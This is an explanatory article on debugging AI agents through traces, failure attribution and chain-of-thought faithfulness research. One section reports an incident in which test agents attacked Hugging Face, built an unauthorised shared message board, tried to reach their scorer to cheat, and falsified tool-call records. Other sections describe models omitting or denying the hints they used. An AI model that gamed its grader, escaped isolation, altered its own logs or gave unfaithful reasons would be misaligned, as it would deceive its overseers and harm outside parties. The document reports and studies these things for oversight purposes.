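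Access rules differ between platforms. In Salesforce, querying platform traces requires a specific set of permissions and read access to the stored records. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes how to export a whole session, including its messages and model calls. The export contains only what the requester is allowed to see. Once the data reaches another company's monitoring product, that product's permissions control who can read the copy.

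Microsoft stores the activity history of Copilot Studio agents in Microsoft 365, in the same location as the builder's Exchange mailbox. The terms for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, don't apply to this history. An administrator can stop future storage, but existing records remain until the company's Microsoft 365 retention policy removes them.

Companies also sometimes lose access to records sooner than they expect. Salesforce's export handles one session per request and covers only sessions that began in the previous 72 hours. If a customer complained on Friday about a conversation from Monday morning, the builder could no longer export it this way, though the original records might still be in Data 360.

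In the TrueFoundry post, Wang recommends writing a policy before turning on content recording. It should cover which environments may record full text, what the software removes, where exports may go, how long the company keeps them and who can read them. This is sensible because personal data is much harder to remove once several systems have copies.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require agents that count as high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people monitor the system in use and identify situations in which it may pose a risk. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

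An agent that only answers questions about parcels would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applications or assesses whether people can get credit generally would. For listed uses such as these, the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

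The Act does not require a log of the model's reasoning, and Article 12 has no general rule that the log must include every prompt and answer. But a log with only durations and token counts would probably record too little for a recruitment agent. If the agent misread "10 years" of experience as "1 year" and rejected the applicant, the employer could find the mistake only if the log included the value the agent used.

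Recording more of these values also means keeping more personal data. Storing parts of the record separately can help, because the employer can then set a different retention period for each. It could keep the events and the values behind each decision for at least six months, and delete the rest of the conversation sooner.

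## Finding the faulty step

If a recruitment agent's log contains "1 year" where the application has "10 years", the employer can go straight to the faulty step. Most failures take longer to locate. A trace may have dozens of steps, all marked OK, and the step that looks wrong may only have passed on an earlier mistake.

### From a wrong answer to a tested cause

A builder can work through a failed run like this:

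1. Write down what each step should have produced, then read from the request onward until the trace departs from it.
2. Compare that step's input with its output and propose a cause.
3. Change one thing that would remove the cause.
4. Rerun the request several times with the change and several times without it.

Suppose a customer of the online shop asks on 6 October whether she can still return a lamp. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, and the lamp arrived three weeks ago, but the agent tells her that the return period has ended.

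| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a topic | The customer's question | Returns |
| Look Up Order | `{"orderNumber": "4302"}` | `{"ordered": "2026-08-28", "delivered": "2026-09-15"}` |
| Check Return Period | `{"startDate": "2026-08-28"}` | `{"eligible": false}` |
| Answer | Both results | "I'm sorry, the return period has ended." |

The answer is wrong, but it agrees with the result above it in the trace, and that result is correct for the date the tool received. The first error is in the input to Check Return Period, where the model put the order date instead of the delivery date the shop wanted.

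The cause might be that `startDate` has no description, or that the lookup lists the order date first. The builder can test the first idea by adding the description "the date the parcel was delivered", and the second by swapping the two dates in a test copy of the lookup. If the builder makes both changes at once and the agent improves, it won't be clear which change helped. Each test needs repeated runs, for the same reason the edited topic descriptions did.

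A retest can also fail because the change has not taken effect in the session being tested. Salesforce tells builders to reactivate an agent after changing it. If users still see the problem, Salesforce advises having them clear their chat history, because their session may have begun before the change.

For some symptoms, builders can start from a list of known possible causes. The first four rows below follow Salesforce's troubleshooting advice, except for the closed gate, which comes from its Agent Script documentation. The last row comes from a case that a Salesforce developer described.

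| What the trace shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong topic | The topics' descriptions or instructions are vague or overlap | Rewrite them so that each topic covers different requests |
| An action missing from the list | The agent lacks permission, or a gate is closed | Check the agent's access rights, then the gate's condition |
| Wrong action | Two actions are too similar, or the instructions are unclear | Remove the competing action or move it to another topic |
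| Wrong argument | The model misread the request, lacks the value or used the wrong data type | Describe the input, set a default or fetch the value in an earlier step |
| Repeated handoff between topics | The condition for the handoff is too broad | Narrow the condition |

Salesforce presents these cases as common but doesn't say how often each occurs, so the table is only a guide to where to look first. The lamp example fits the fourth row, but a rerun is needed to confirm any of the listed causes.

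Sometimes the fault is in the documents an agent searches rather than in the agent itself. Salesforce's *Investigate Agent Sessions and Intents*, a training unit, follows a fictional builder called Alex, whose agent confuses hotel guests about cancellations. He starts with quality scores, filters for low-scoring conversations that ended with a handover to a person, and opens their traces. When a guest asks about cancelling because of illness, the agent retrieves the general cancellation policy, repeats it, and never searches for medical exceptions. Alex also reads the articles named in the traces and finds that none of them covers medical emergencies, so a better search would have found nothing. A builder who read only the traces might have blamed the search.

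Alex merges the articles into one and rewrites the agent's instructions, and three weeks later the scores are much better. The scores are invented, but real builders will recognise the flaw in his method, which is that he made both repairs at once and can't tell whether the new instructions had any effect. That may not matter to a hotel that only wants fewer complaints, but a company with the same fault in five agents would want to know which repair to copy.

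Starting from scores is also slow, because Salesforce's software typically takes four to five hours after a conversation closes to identify what the user wanted. A builder handling an urgent complaint can open the trace immediately.

### Four handoffs in a loop

Repetition is easy to miss in a long list of steps. AgentLens, Salesforce's trace viewer, draws the run instead. One view shows the topics and the handoffs between them, and another shows the steps within a single topic. An inspector shows each step in detail, including the prompt and any variables that changed.

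Mohith Shrivastava, the Salesforce developer who built AgentLens, used it on one of his own sample agents. The diagram showed the conversation passing from the Routing topic to the Fulfillment topic four times in a loop, which a backward-pointing arrow made obvious. The handoff condition was too broad. He described the diagram to a coding assistant, which tightened the condition.

The diagram showed the repetition, but the cause was in the script. Shrivastava doesn't print the condition, but if it were "the customer has given an order number", it would still be true when the conversation came back to Routing, and Routing would hand the conversation to Fulfillment again. A narrower condition could also require that Fulfillment has not yet dealt with the order. The product search that kept running because its variable still held "shoes" had the same kind of fault.

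This is one example from the tool's author, who doesn't report how the agent behaved afterwards. A condition can also become too narrow, so the reruns should include a few requests that still need to reach Fulfillment.

### Why the first visible error may not be the cause

Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the step that caused a failure. They mostly study it in systems where several agents share a task, with one planning, others searching or writing code, and perhaps another checking the results. In these systems, a mistake can pass through several agents before anyone notices it.

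*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. This is often later than the first mistake. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later, the paper attributes the failure to the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until then.

Suppose the shop adds an agent that approves refunds. The first agent misreads €60 as €600, and the approving agent approves the refund without checking the amount. Under this definition, the approval is the decisive step. Using one label per failure makes it possible to score attribution methods, but the builder may need to fix both the misreading and the missing check.

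A model's output varies, so it's hard to establish from one run that failure was inevitable. A builder with enough reruns could estimate the probability of success after each step,

$$V_t = \Pr(\text{success} \mid o_1, \dots, o_t),$$

where $o_1, \dots, o_t$ are the recorded steps up to step $t$. If $V_t$ is 0.9 before the agent misreads the amount, 0.6 afterwards and 0 once the refund is approved, both steps did damage. The fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is the smaller one because the approver usually catches such mistakes.

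The first step with an error status can also come after the cause. In Salesforce's failed account lookup, the action had the status ERROR, but the search beneath it had already come back empty with the status OK.

Even experts with a complete trace disagree about which step was decisive. Chen and colleagues had annotators label failures independently before discussing them, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for which agent was responsible and 0.64 for which step was decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts for this ambiguity with a benchmark that allows several expert perspectives on a failure. The benchmark also includes the annotators' reasons, so a method can be judged on its reasons too.

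### How well software finds the step

Several collections of failed runs exist for testing automatic attribution, and they test different abilities. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, labels whole runs by failure type. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* points out that it therefore can't test whether a method finds the right step.

TRAIL (Deshpande et al., 2025) combines a taxonomy of agent failures with human-annotated traces. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti et al., 2026) reports that leading language models were unreliable at finding and diagnosing the failures.

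Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from the 2025 paper *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* by Zhang and colleagues, is used to test whether a method can identify both the agent responsible for a failure and the faulty step. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) report that language models' step-level accuracy on the dataset is between 14% and 52%. This range is so wide that it probably covers quite different set-ups.

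The task is difficult partly because Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases, developers can't reliably identify the cause of the failure from the outputs alone. They built TraceElephant to measure how much the missing inputs matter. It has 220 failed runs from three systems, and each step includes everything the agent received, what it produced and any tool records. It also includes each system's design, its agents' configuration and a working copy for reruns.

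Chen and colleagues compared five ways of using a language model to find the decisive step. In these tests, the model had the correct solution to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Go through it step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Narrow it down by binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Let an agent search the trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
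| The same, with reruns to test its suspicions | 66.7% | 33.3% |

*ReCast* (2026), which uses 175 of these runs, counts an average of 25.1 candidate steps per run, so a random guess would find the faulty step about 4% of the time. The best method does far better but still picks the wrong step in two cases out of three. It is much better at identifying the agent at fault, which would at least show a builder which agent's prompt to read first. Chen and colleagues tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better.

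Binary search did badly at finding the faulty step, although it works well on ordinary lists, where a single comparison rules out half the items. This may be because a model can't judge half a trace without the rest. For example, a date that looks fine in the first half may be wrong only because of a rule in the second.

The paper reports that reruns improved step-level accuracy by 10%, but that is a relative figure. Based on the percentages for each system, reruns raised the number of correct steps from 67 to 73 out of 220. Without the correct solution, which a builder investigating a live conversation often won't have, accuracy was 27.6% with reruns and 26.1% without them.

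Inputs made a larger difference. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the information about the system's design, the searching agent's accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell from 30% to 17%. Removing only the inputs lowered it to 19%. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave these inputs out, so anyone who wants to use automatic attribution should turn on content recording first.

Other recent tools look for violations of known rules instead of a single faulty step. Vineis and colleagues describe two from 2026. AgentPex, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, has a language model check whether runs meet safety and formatting requirements. AgentFixer, by Mulian and colleagues, searches logs for parsing errors, calls that break a tool's schema and inconsistent reasoning, then proposes corrections. Ordinary code can check a schema exactly, but identifying inconsistent reasoning takes judgement.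 A violation of either kind may not have caused the failure, and the lamp example contains no violation, since an order date is a valid date.

Vineis and colleagues themselves compare what an agent treats as settled with the evidence in its trace. They break the user's goal into requirements. At each step, they record three yes-or-no values for each requirement:

- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled
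- whether anything the agent wrote supports it
- whether anything a tool or the environment returned supports it

If an agent gives a delivery date when the last two values are "no", the report flags a mismatch. The builder can then look for the first step where the mismatch appeared. The check is weaker if the agent writes an invented date in its reasoning before using it, because the agent's own text then supports the date and the method classes it as "self grounded" instead of as a mismatch. The check could also miss the fault in the lamp example, where a tool result does support the answer. Vineis and colleagues designed the report to explain a run and don't present it as a failure detector.

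### Editing a step and rerunning from there

The most direct way to test a suspected step is to edit it and see what the agent does next. The software restores the agent to its state just before the step, makes the edit and reruns everything that follows. In the lamp example, the builder would replace the order date in the tool call with the delivery date. If the agent then tells the customer that she can return the lamp, the wrong date caused the false answer. The test doesn't explain why the model chose the wrong date.

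In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) present AGDebugger, a tool for editing agents' messages. They first interviewed five developers at Microsoft, who described saving all their agents' messages to one text file and reading it afterwards. A single task could produce 50 to 100 messages or more. AGDebugger saves the agents' state before each message, including changes made by tools, so the user can go back to any message, edit it and continue from there.

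Fourteen participants used it on tasks that a team of five agents kept getting wrong. One task was to find how many at bats the Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 regular season had that year, and the recorded attempt ran to 71 messages. The participants looked for the mistake, then edited messages to steer the agents towards the right answer. They mostly made instructions more specific, simplified the agents' tasks or changed the plan.

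Such an edit repairs only one run, so the builder still has to make a lasting change to a prompt, a tool or the code. If a participant corrects the plan by hand, for example, the next run starts with the agents' own plan again. Epperson and colleagues also list a more basic open problem, how to tell whether an edit had an effect. Agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without help, so the builder should also rerun the agents several times from the same point without the edit.

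*DoVer* (2025) automates the process. Its software reads the log, proposes which step caused the failure, makes a matching edit and checks whether the run improves. This tests the proposed explanation, whereas attribution from logs alone can leave a plausible one untested. An edit that doesn't help is harder to interpret, because the agent may have ignored it. *DoVer* therefore also uses a language model to label whether the agents carried out the edit, but these labels could be wrong. The experiments covered web searches and mathematics problems. Adding the necessary save points to existing systems took considerable engineering work.

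Edits are riskier when an agent acts on the outside world. If the shop's agent has already sent a refund, restoring its earlier state won't bring the money back, and a rerun could send a second refund. The builder needs test copies of the tools that take these outside actions.

Testing every step would also require many reruns. For a run of 25 steps, trying two edits at each step and repeating each one 20 times would take 1,000 reruns. Cha and colleagues try to predict which steps are worth testing. They removed events from recorded runs, measured how much the outcome and the later steps changed, and trained a small model to predict the size of the change from features such as an event's position in the flow of messages. On types of trace absent from its training data, the model's top five predictions covered 93% of the events that mattered most. A simpler version covered 73%, and random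 picks covered 45% in the overall comparison.

But an event can strongly affect the answer without being faulty. In the lamp example, deleting the order lookup would change the answer more than almost any other edit, even though the lookup worked correctly. A ranking like this can reduce the number of steps to examine, but the builder still has to know what each of those steps should have produced.

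### Whether trace tools help people

Salesforce says developers can use AgentLens to debug an agent's script "in minutes", but offers no comparison with other methods. The best controlled evidence comes from *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026), which tested a debugger for agents that write and repair software. The debugger displays a run as two parallel conversations, one between the agent's program and the model and one between the program and the tools. Developers can pause the agent, step through its run, and edit a prompt or a tool call before it takes effect.

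Twelve participants completed one task about understanding a run and two about finding bugs. They used either AgentStepper or the raw log with any viewing tool they liked.

| Measure | Raw log | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 17% | 60% |
| Score for understanding the run | 64% | 67% |
| Frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The difference in bugs found is large, though with twelve participants the exact figures are uncertain. The difference in understanding is too small to support much of a conclusion. With the raw log, people could evidently follow what the agent had done but had trouble working out what was wrong with its program.

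The study tests a better display with added controls. Both groups had a record of the run, so the study doesn't show how useful it is to have a trace at all. The bugs were in the agent's program, which is ordinary code, so the result may not apply to a badly worded topic description. The figures also don't measure time.

This evidence therefore doesn't show whether traces help people repair agents faster. A direct test would give two groups of builders the same faulty agent, with its traces for one group and only the conversations for the other. It would then measure how long each group took to produce a version that passed repeated tests, since a single successful run could be luck.

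*InconLens* (2026) argues that tools that display a single run also don't explain why an agent behaves differently when it repeats the same task. Suppose the agent passes the delivery date to the return check in 14 of 20 runs and the order date in the other six. A builder who opens only a failed run may blame something that appears in the successful ones too. Comparing several runs helps rule out such explanations, although the first difference between them may be harmless, such as a rephrased sentence.

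### Reading the records of 1,300 agent runs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed what the agents had done and why. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

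They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, most of them very long, often with millions of tokens. They also had the contents of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. By matching messages to transcripts, they could work out which agents had written and read each message. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

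METR checked how complete the records were by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the actions that had produced them. It concluded that the records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had made the event record show a tool call that differed from the command that ran. METR found only small, obvious tests of this but can't rule out subtler cases. An ordinary business therefore has good reason to compare important calls with a log the agent can't change.

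METR inferred the agents' motives mostly from their chains of thought. It had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 participants that joined in the busiest hour and tag the reasons they expressed, with several tags allowed for each. Of these participants, 97 were tagged as wanting to access the scorer, the program that would grade their work, or learn how it operated. 89 were tagged as wanting to find a solution to their task or other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The main motive was classified as the scorer for around 60% and as solutions or other attempts for roughly 30%. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and it thought these two motives were often hard to separate.

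The agents' actions fit the emphasis on the scorer. Many were convinced that their task had no legitimate solution. They had already worked out the answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way, so learning how the scorer worked would have been more useful to them than another copy of the answers. In fact, OpenAI had not switched on such a check. METR could find the agents' belief in the transcripts, but needed information from OpenAI to establish that it was false.

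The AI agents that did most of the reading were a weak point in the investigation. They missed a large amount of data for one draft figure and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One participant had described a malicious change in harmless-sounding terms, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and that agent replied that the first might have overstated the concern. Both analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the attackers also used, and METR couldn't rule out that the analysis was deliberately misleading.

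METR's account of what caused the attack, the most visible failure, starts with the tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the instructions require, and METR says that an impossible task drives agents to look for ways to cheat. That doesn't fully explain the attack, because the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and very few held back. Blocking only the route to Hugging Face would fix neither the broken tasks nor the agents' willingness to act outside them.

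METR could not test this explanation by replay because, after the incident, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. The investigators couldn't give the model a solvable task in the same environment and see whether it still joined in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. For a more thorough investigation, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how they influenced the behaviour.

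## Whether the written reasoning reports what drove the action

METR inferred the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly from their chains of thought. If an agent wrote that it wanted to learn how the scorer worked but joined the attack for another reason, METR would have miscounted that agent, however carefully the investigators read. A builder who reads line 4 of the order trace takes the same risk. Faithfulness is the degree to which reasoning text reports the factors that caused the model's output. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) quotes an earlier definition of a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

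Faithfulness is different from correctness. Suppose the agent in the lamp example had written, "The return period starts on the order date, so I'll use 28 August." This reasoning would be wrong under the shop's rule, but it would be faithful if it was why the model entered that date. Yao and colleagues checked only correctness when they read their agent's thoughts.

Faithfulness is also different from plausibility, which is how convincing a reader finds an explanation. Suppose the agent called Look Up Order only because it came first in the list. The explanation "The customer has given an order number" would then be true and convince most readers, but it would be unfaithful.

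Vineis and colleagues use "faithful" in another sense, to describe an explanation that agrees with the recorded trace. Such an explanation can still repeat a reason that the model wrote into the trace but that did not drive its action.

Researchers can't read the causes of an output directly from the text, so they change something and measure the effect. They add a hint to the input and check whether the model mentions it, or damage the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. With agents, they can also rewrite the thought before a tool call and check whether the call changes to match.

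### Adding a hint to the question

The hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep only the questions where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

If the model switched to the hinted answer $s$ times and mentioned the hint in $m$ of those cases, the measure is

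$$F = \frac{m}{s}.$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hints added, it switches to the hinted answer on 240 questions and mentions the hint on 60 of them, so $F$ is 25%.

Some of those switches would have happened anyway, because a model's answers vary between runs. Researchers can estimate how many from the switches to options that nobody hinted at. Each question has two such options. If the model made $r = 40$ switches to them in total, each attracted about 20, and chance alone would have sent about 20 to the hinted option as well. With $k$ options, the corrected measure is

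$$F_c = \frac{m}{s - \dfrac{r}{k-2}} = \frac{60}{240 - 20} \approx 27\%.$$

The correction matters more for a weak hint. With 50 switches and 10 mentions, subtracting the same 20 chance switches would raise the measure from 20% to 33%. The correction assumes that the model drifts to each remaining option equally often. Choosing the hinted option at random helps, because a tempting wrong answer is then no more likely to be hinted than any other wrong answer.

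*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of test well known. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). Models chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Across the tests, such cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. These models reasoned in words only because the prompt told them to, so models trained to reason might have done better.

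In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint and corrected for answers that switched by chance. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rate was often below 20%, the figure *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where reasoning models explicitly denied seeing a hint while using it.

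Small open-weight models can do even worse. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested three and found that their written reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of cases, whatever the hint. A second model judged whether the hint was present in substance, and it agreed with the researchers' labels 80% of the time. Outside researchers can't run this test properly on hosted models because they see at most a summary of the reasoning.

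### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

A hint test shows whether the model names an influence, but not whether it needed its reasoning to reach the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested the latter on a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 chains of thought for each question.

In the first test, researchers cut a chain of thought after each sentence and made the model answer from the sentences so far. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as it does after all six, the last five didn't change the answer. In the second test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue reasoning from there and recorded its new answer.

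One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When a mistake inserted into its reasoning changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and picked 4.67%. The corrupted sentence clearly influenced the answer, even though the question still contained the correct number.

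Each score below is roughly the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short or added a mistake, averaged over all the points where they did so. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (mixed exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 |

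The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions, but less than 10% on the school science questions.

Lanham and colleagues also tested two other ways that written reasoning could improve a model's answers without describing how the model reached them. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that extra tokens don't help merely by giving the model more room to compute. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which is evidence against the model hiding information in its choice of words.

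If the answer stays the same when the written reasoning is changed or removed, the model didn't need the text, but the text could still describe the considerations behind the answer. For example, a model that knows sound can't travel through a vacuum may answer correctly without writing this down, and writing it down would not be misleading. If the answer does change, the model used the text, but it may also have used information that the text leaves out.

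### Whether leaving out a hint is misreporting

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation is spread over a very large number of operations, so any short account of it leaves things out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still report the rest of the reasoning accurately.

Their first piece of evidence comes from replacing each chain that had failed the hint test with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of the set-ups, and in 60% of cases in one. The model's answers therefore depended on some of the reasoning that the hint test counts as unfaithful.

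They also measured how the hint influenced the answer, and found that part of its influence passed through reasoning that never mentioned it. This could happen if the professor's opinion leads the model to write a good argument for C, and that argument then leads it to choose C. A reader of that chain would see the argument, but not why the model had looked for one.

Their third test sampled many chains for the same hinted question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ would mention the hint. If $c$ of $n$ sampled chains mention it, the estimate is

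$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

This reached nearly 90% with 16 chains when Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was given the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that single chains are often merely incomplete.

This result is less reassuring than it looks, because even if each chain mentioned the hint only 13% of the time, at least one chain in 16 would mention it about 90% of the time. A builder usually has only one trace of the run that went wrong, so the rate for a single chain is the relevant one. Sampling more chains also made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or was a pattern of black squares marking an answer.

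The objection is right that a missing hint doesn't prove a model's written reasons false, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. But under the definition used here, leaving out a decisive factor still makes the reasoning less faithful, and for some purposes the omission is the main problem. A builder who wants to know whether an agent would have acted differently without a phrase in a tool's description can't learn this from reasoning that never mentions the phrase. When a model writes that it didn't see a hint it used, its reasoning contains a false statement as well as an omission.

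### Contradictory answers without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, so researchers have looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The correct answer to exactly one question in each pair is Yes.

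Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, received two questions about an Indian river and an Argentine salt flat. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned from the hemispheres and answered No in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered No in 126 of 200 runs. A sample of its reasoning included the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but the second drops the hemisphere comparison, which would have led to Yes.

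Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 pairs and had 15 instruction-tuned models answer each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other
- its answers to that type of question leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points
- the question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning

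| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

The low rates for reasoning models are compatible with the high rates from hint tests. Hint tests count only the cases where a known cue changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate their rates over all pairs, including those where the model had no bias to leave out of its reasoning, and they look for only one kind of bias.

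They also consider whether a different wording may lead the model to recall different facts. The model could then report the facts it used and still reach contradictory conclusions. But they point out that models sometimes kept the same facts for one question and altered them for the other in the direction of the bias. When they collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions, so some were noise.

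*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses counterfactual experiments to find what influences a model's behaviour, without relying on a single planted cue. Besides the usual unfaithful reasoning, it found cases where the model gave no false cause for its action, but a reader couldn't have predicted the action from the reasoning. These cases are probably harder for a builder to catch than a false reason, because the text contains nothing to disprove.

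### Rewriting the thought before an action

Agents allow a more direct test, because each thought comes before a recorded action. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes the procedure formally. It is the same edit and rerun as for a suspected step, except that the edit replaces a thought with one that contradicts it. For a single tool call $a$, with original thought $z$, replacement $z'$ and the rest of the input $c$ unchanged, the effect is

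$$\Delta_z = \Pr(a \mid c, z) - \Pr(a \mid c, z').$$

In the order example, a builder running an open-weight model could replace line 4 with "The customer wants the parcel sent elsewhere. I should change the address." If the agent calls Look Up Order in 19 of 20 runs with the original thought and in 3 of 20 with the new one, $\Delta_z$ is about 0.8.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) used 400 pairs of possible actions from ALFWorld and gave the model a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The original model followed the argument in 81.75% of cases, and the model trained with the paper's method followed it in 28.25%. The retrained model still chose the better action more often when it used its own reasoning (86.5%) than when it used none (80.75%). A model that usually rejects an inserted argument may therefore still rely on its own reasoning.

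*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) has the best test of this kind. An agent has to move every unlocked log file into an archive without touching a locked one. Between the agent's commands, a background job sometimes locks or unlocks a file. The job reports which file it switched but not the new state, so the agent has to work out the state from the history.

Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. They had the agent reason about each history separately, then swapped the reasoning within each pair. In the first set of pairs, the file's lock status never changed after the start.

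| History | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B moved the file | Qwen3.5-9B moved the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| File unlocked | File unlocked | 45 of 114 | 41 of 104 |
| File locked | File locked | 0 of 114 | 0 of 104 |
| File locked | File unlocked | 43 of 114 | 41 of 104 |

With the wrong reasoning, the agent broke the rule about as often as it had correctly moved the file in the unlocked version, even though its input still contained the file's true state. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning the same affected the decision to move the file in at most two pairs.

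In a second set of pairs, the background job had switched the file once. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs with the swapped reasoning and in 7 with its own. It rarely moved the file even when the file was unlocked and the reasoning was its own, so the swap could make little difference.

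When Mouseli and Moayedi edited just the statements about the lock in the agent's reasoning, its decision changed in only one pair. The agent seems to have followed the conclusion and plan in the text rather than each stated fact. So a builder who finds a false statement in a chain of thought can't assume that it caused the wrong call.

The content of the reasoning as a whole affected whether Qwen3-8B followed the locking rule. On 400 saved prompts, the model broke the rule in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it wrote no reasoning, and in 6% when it used its own reasoning. When dots of the same length replaced the reasoning, it broke the rule in 47% of attempts. With an accurate table of every lock placed just before the command, it still broke the rule in 32%.

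Even when reasoning drives an action, the later part of the reasoning may not affect it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze and interrupted its reasoning at many points to force a choice of direction. The direction it chose when interrupted typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated its choice in words, the statement came a median of 523 tokens after that point. A sentence like "So I'll go left" therefore usually reports a choice already made. The earlier text could still have produced that choice, and when the researchers transplanted the start of the reasoning from another decision, the forced choices followed the transplanted text.

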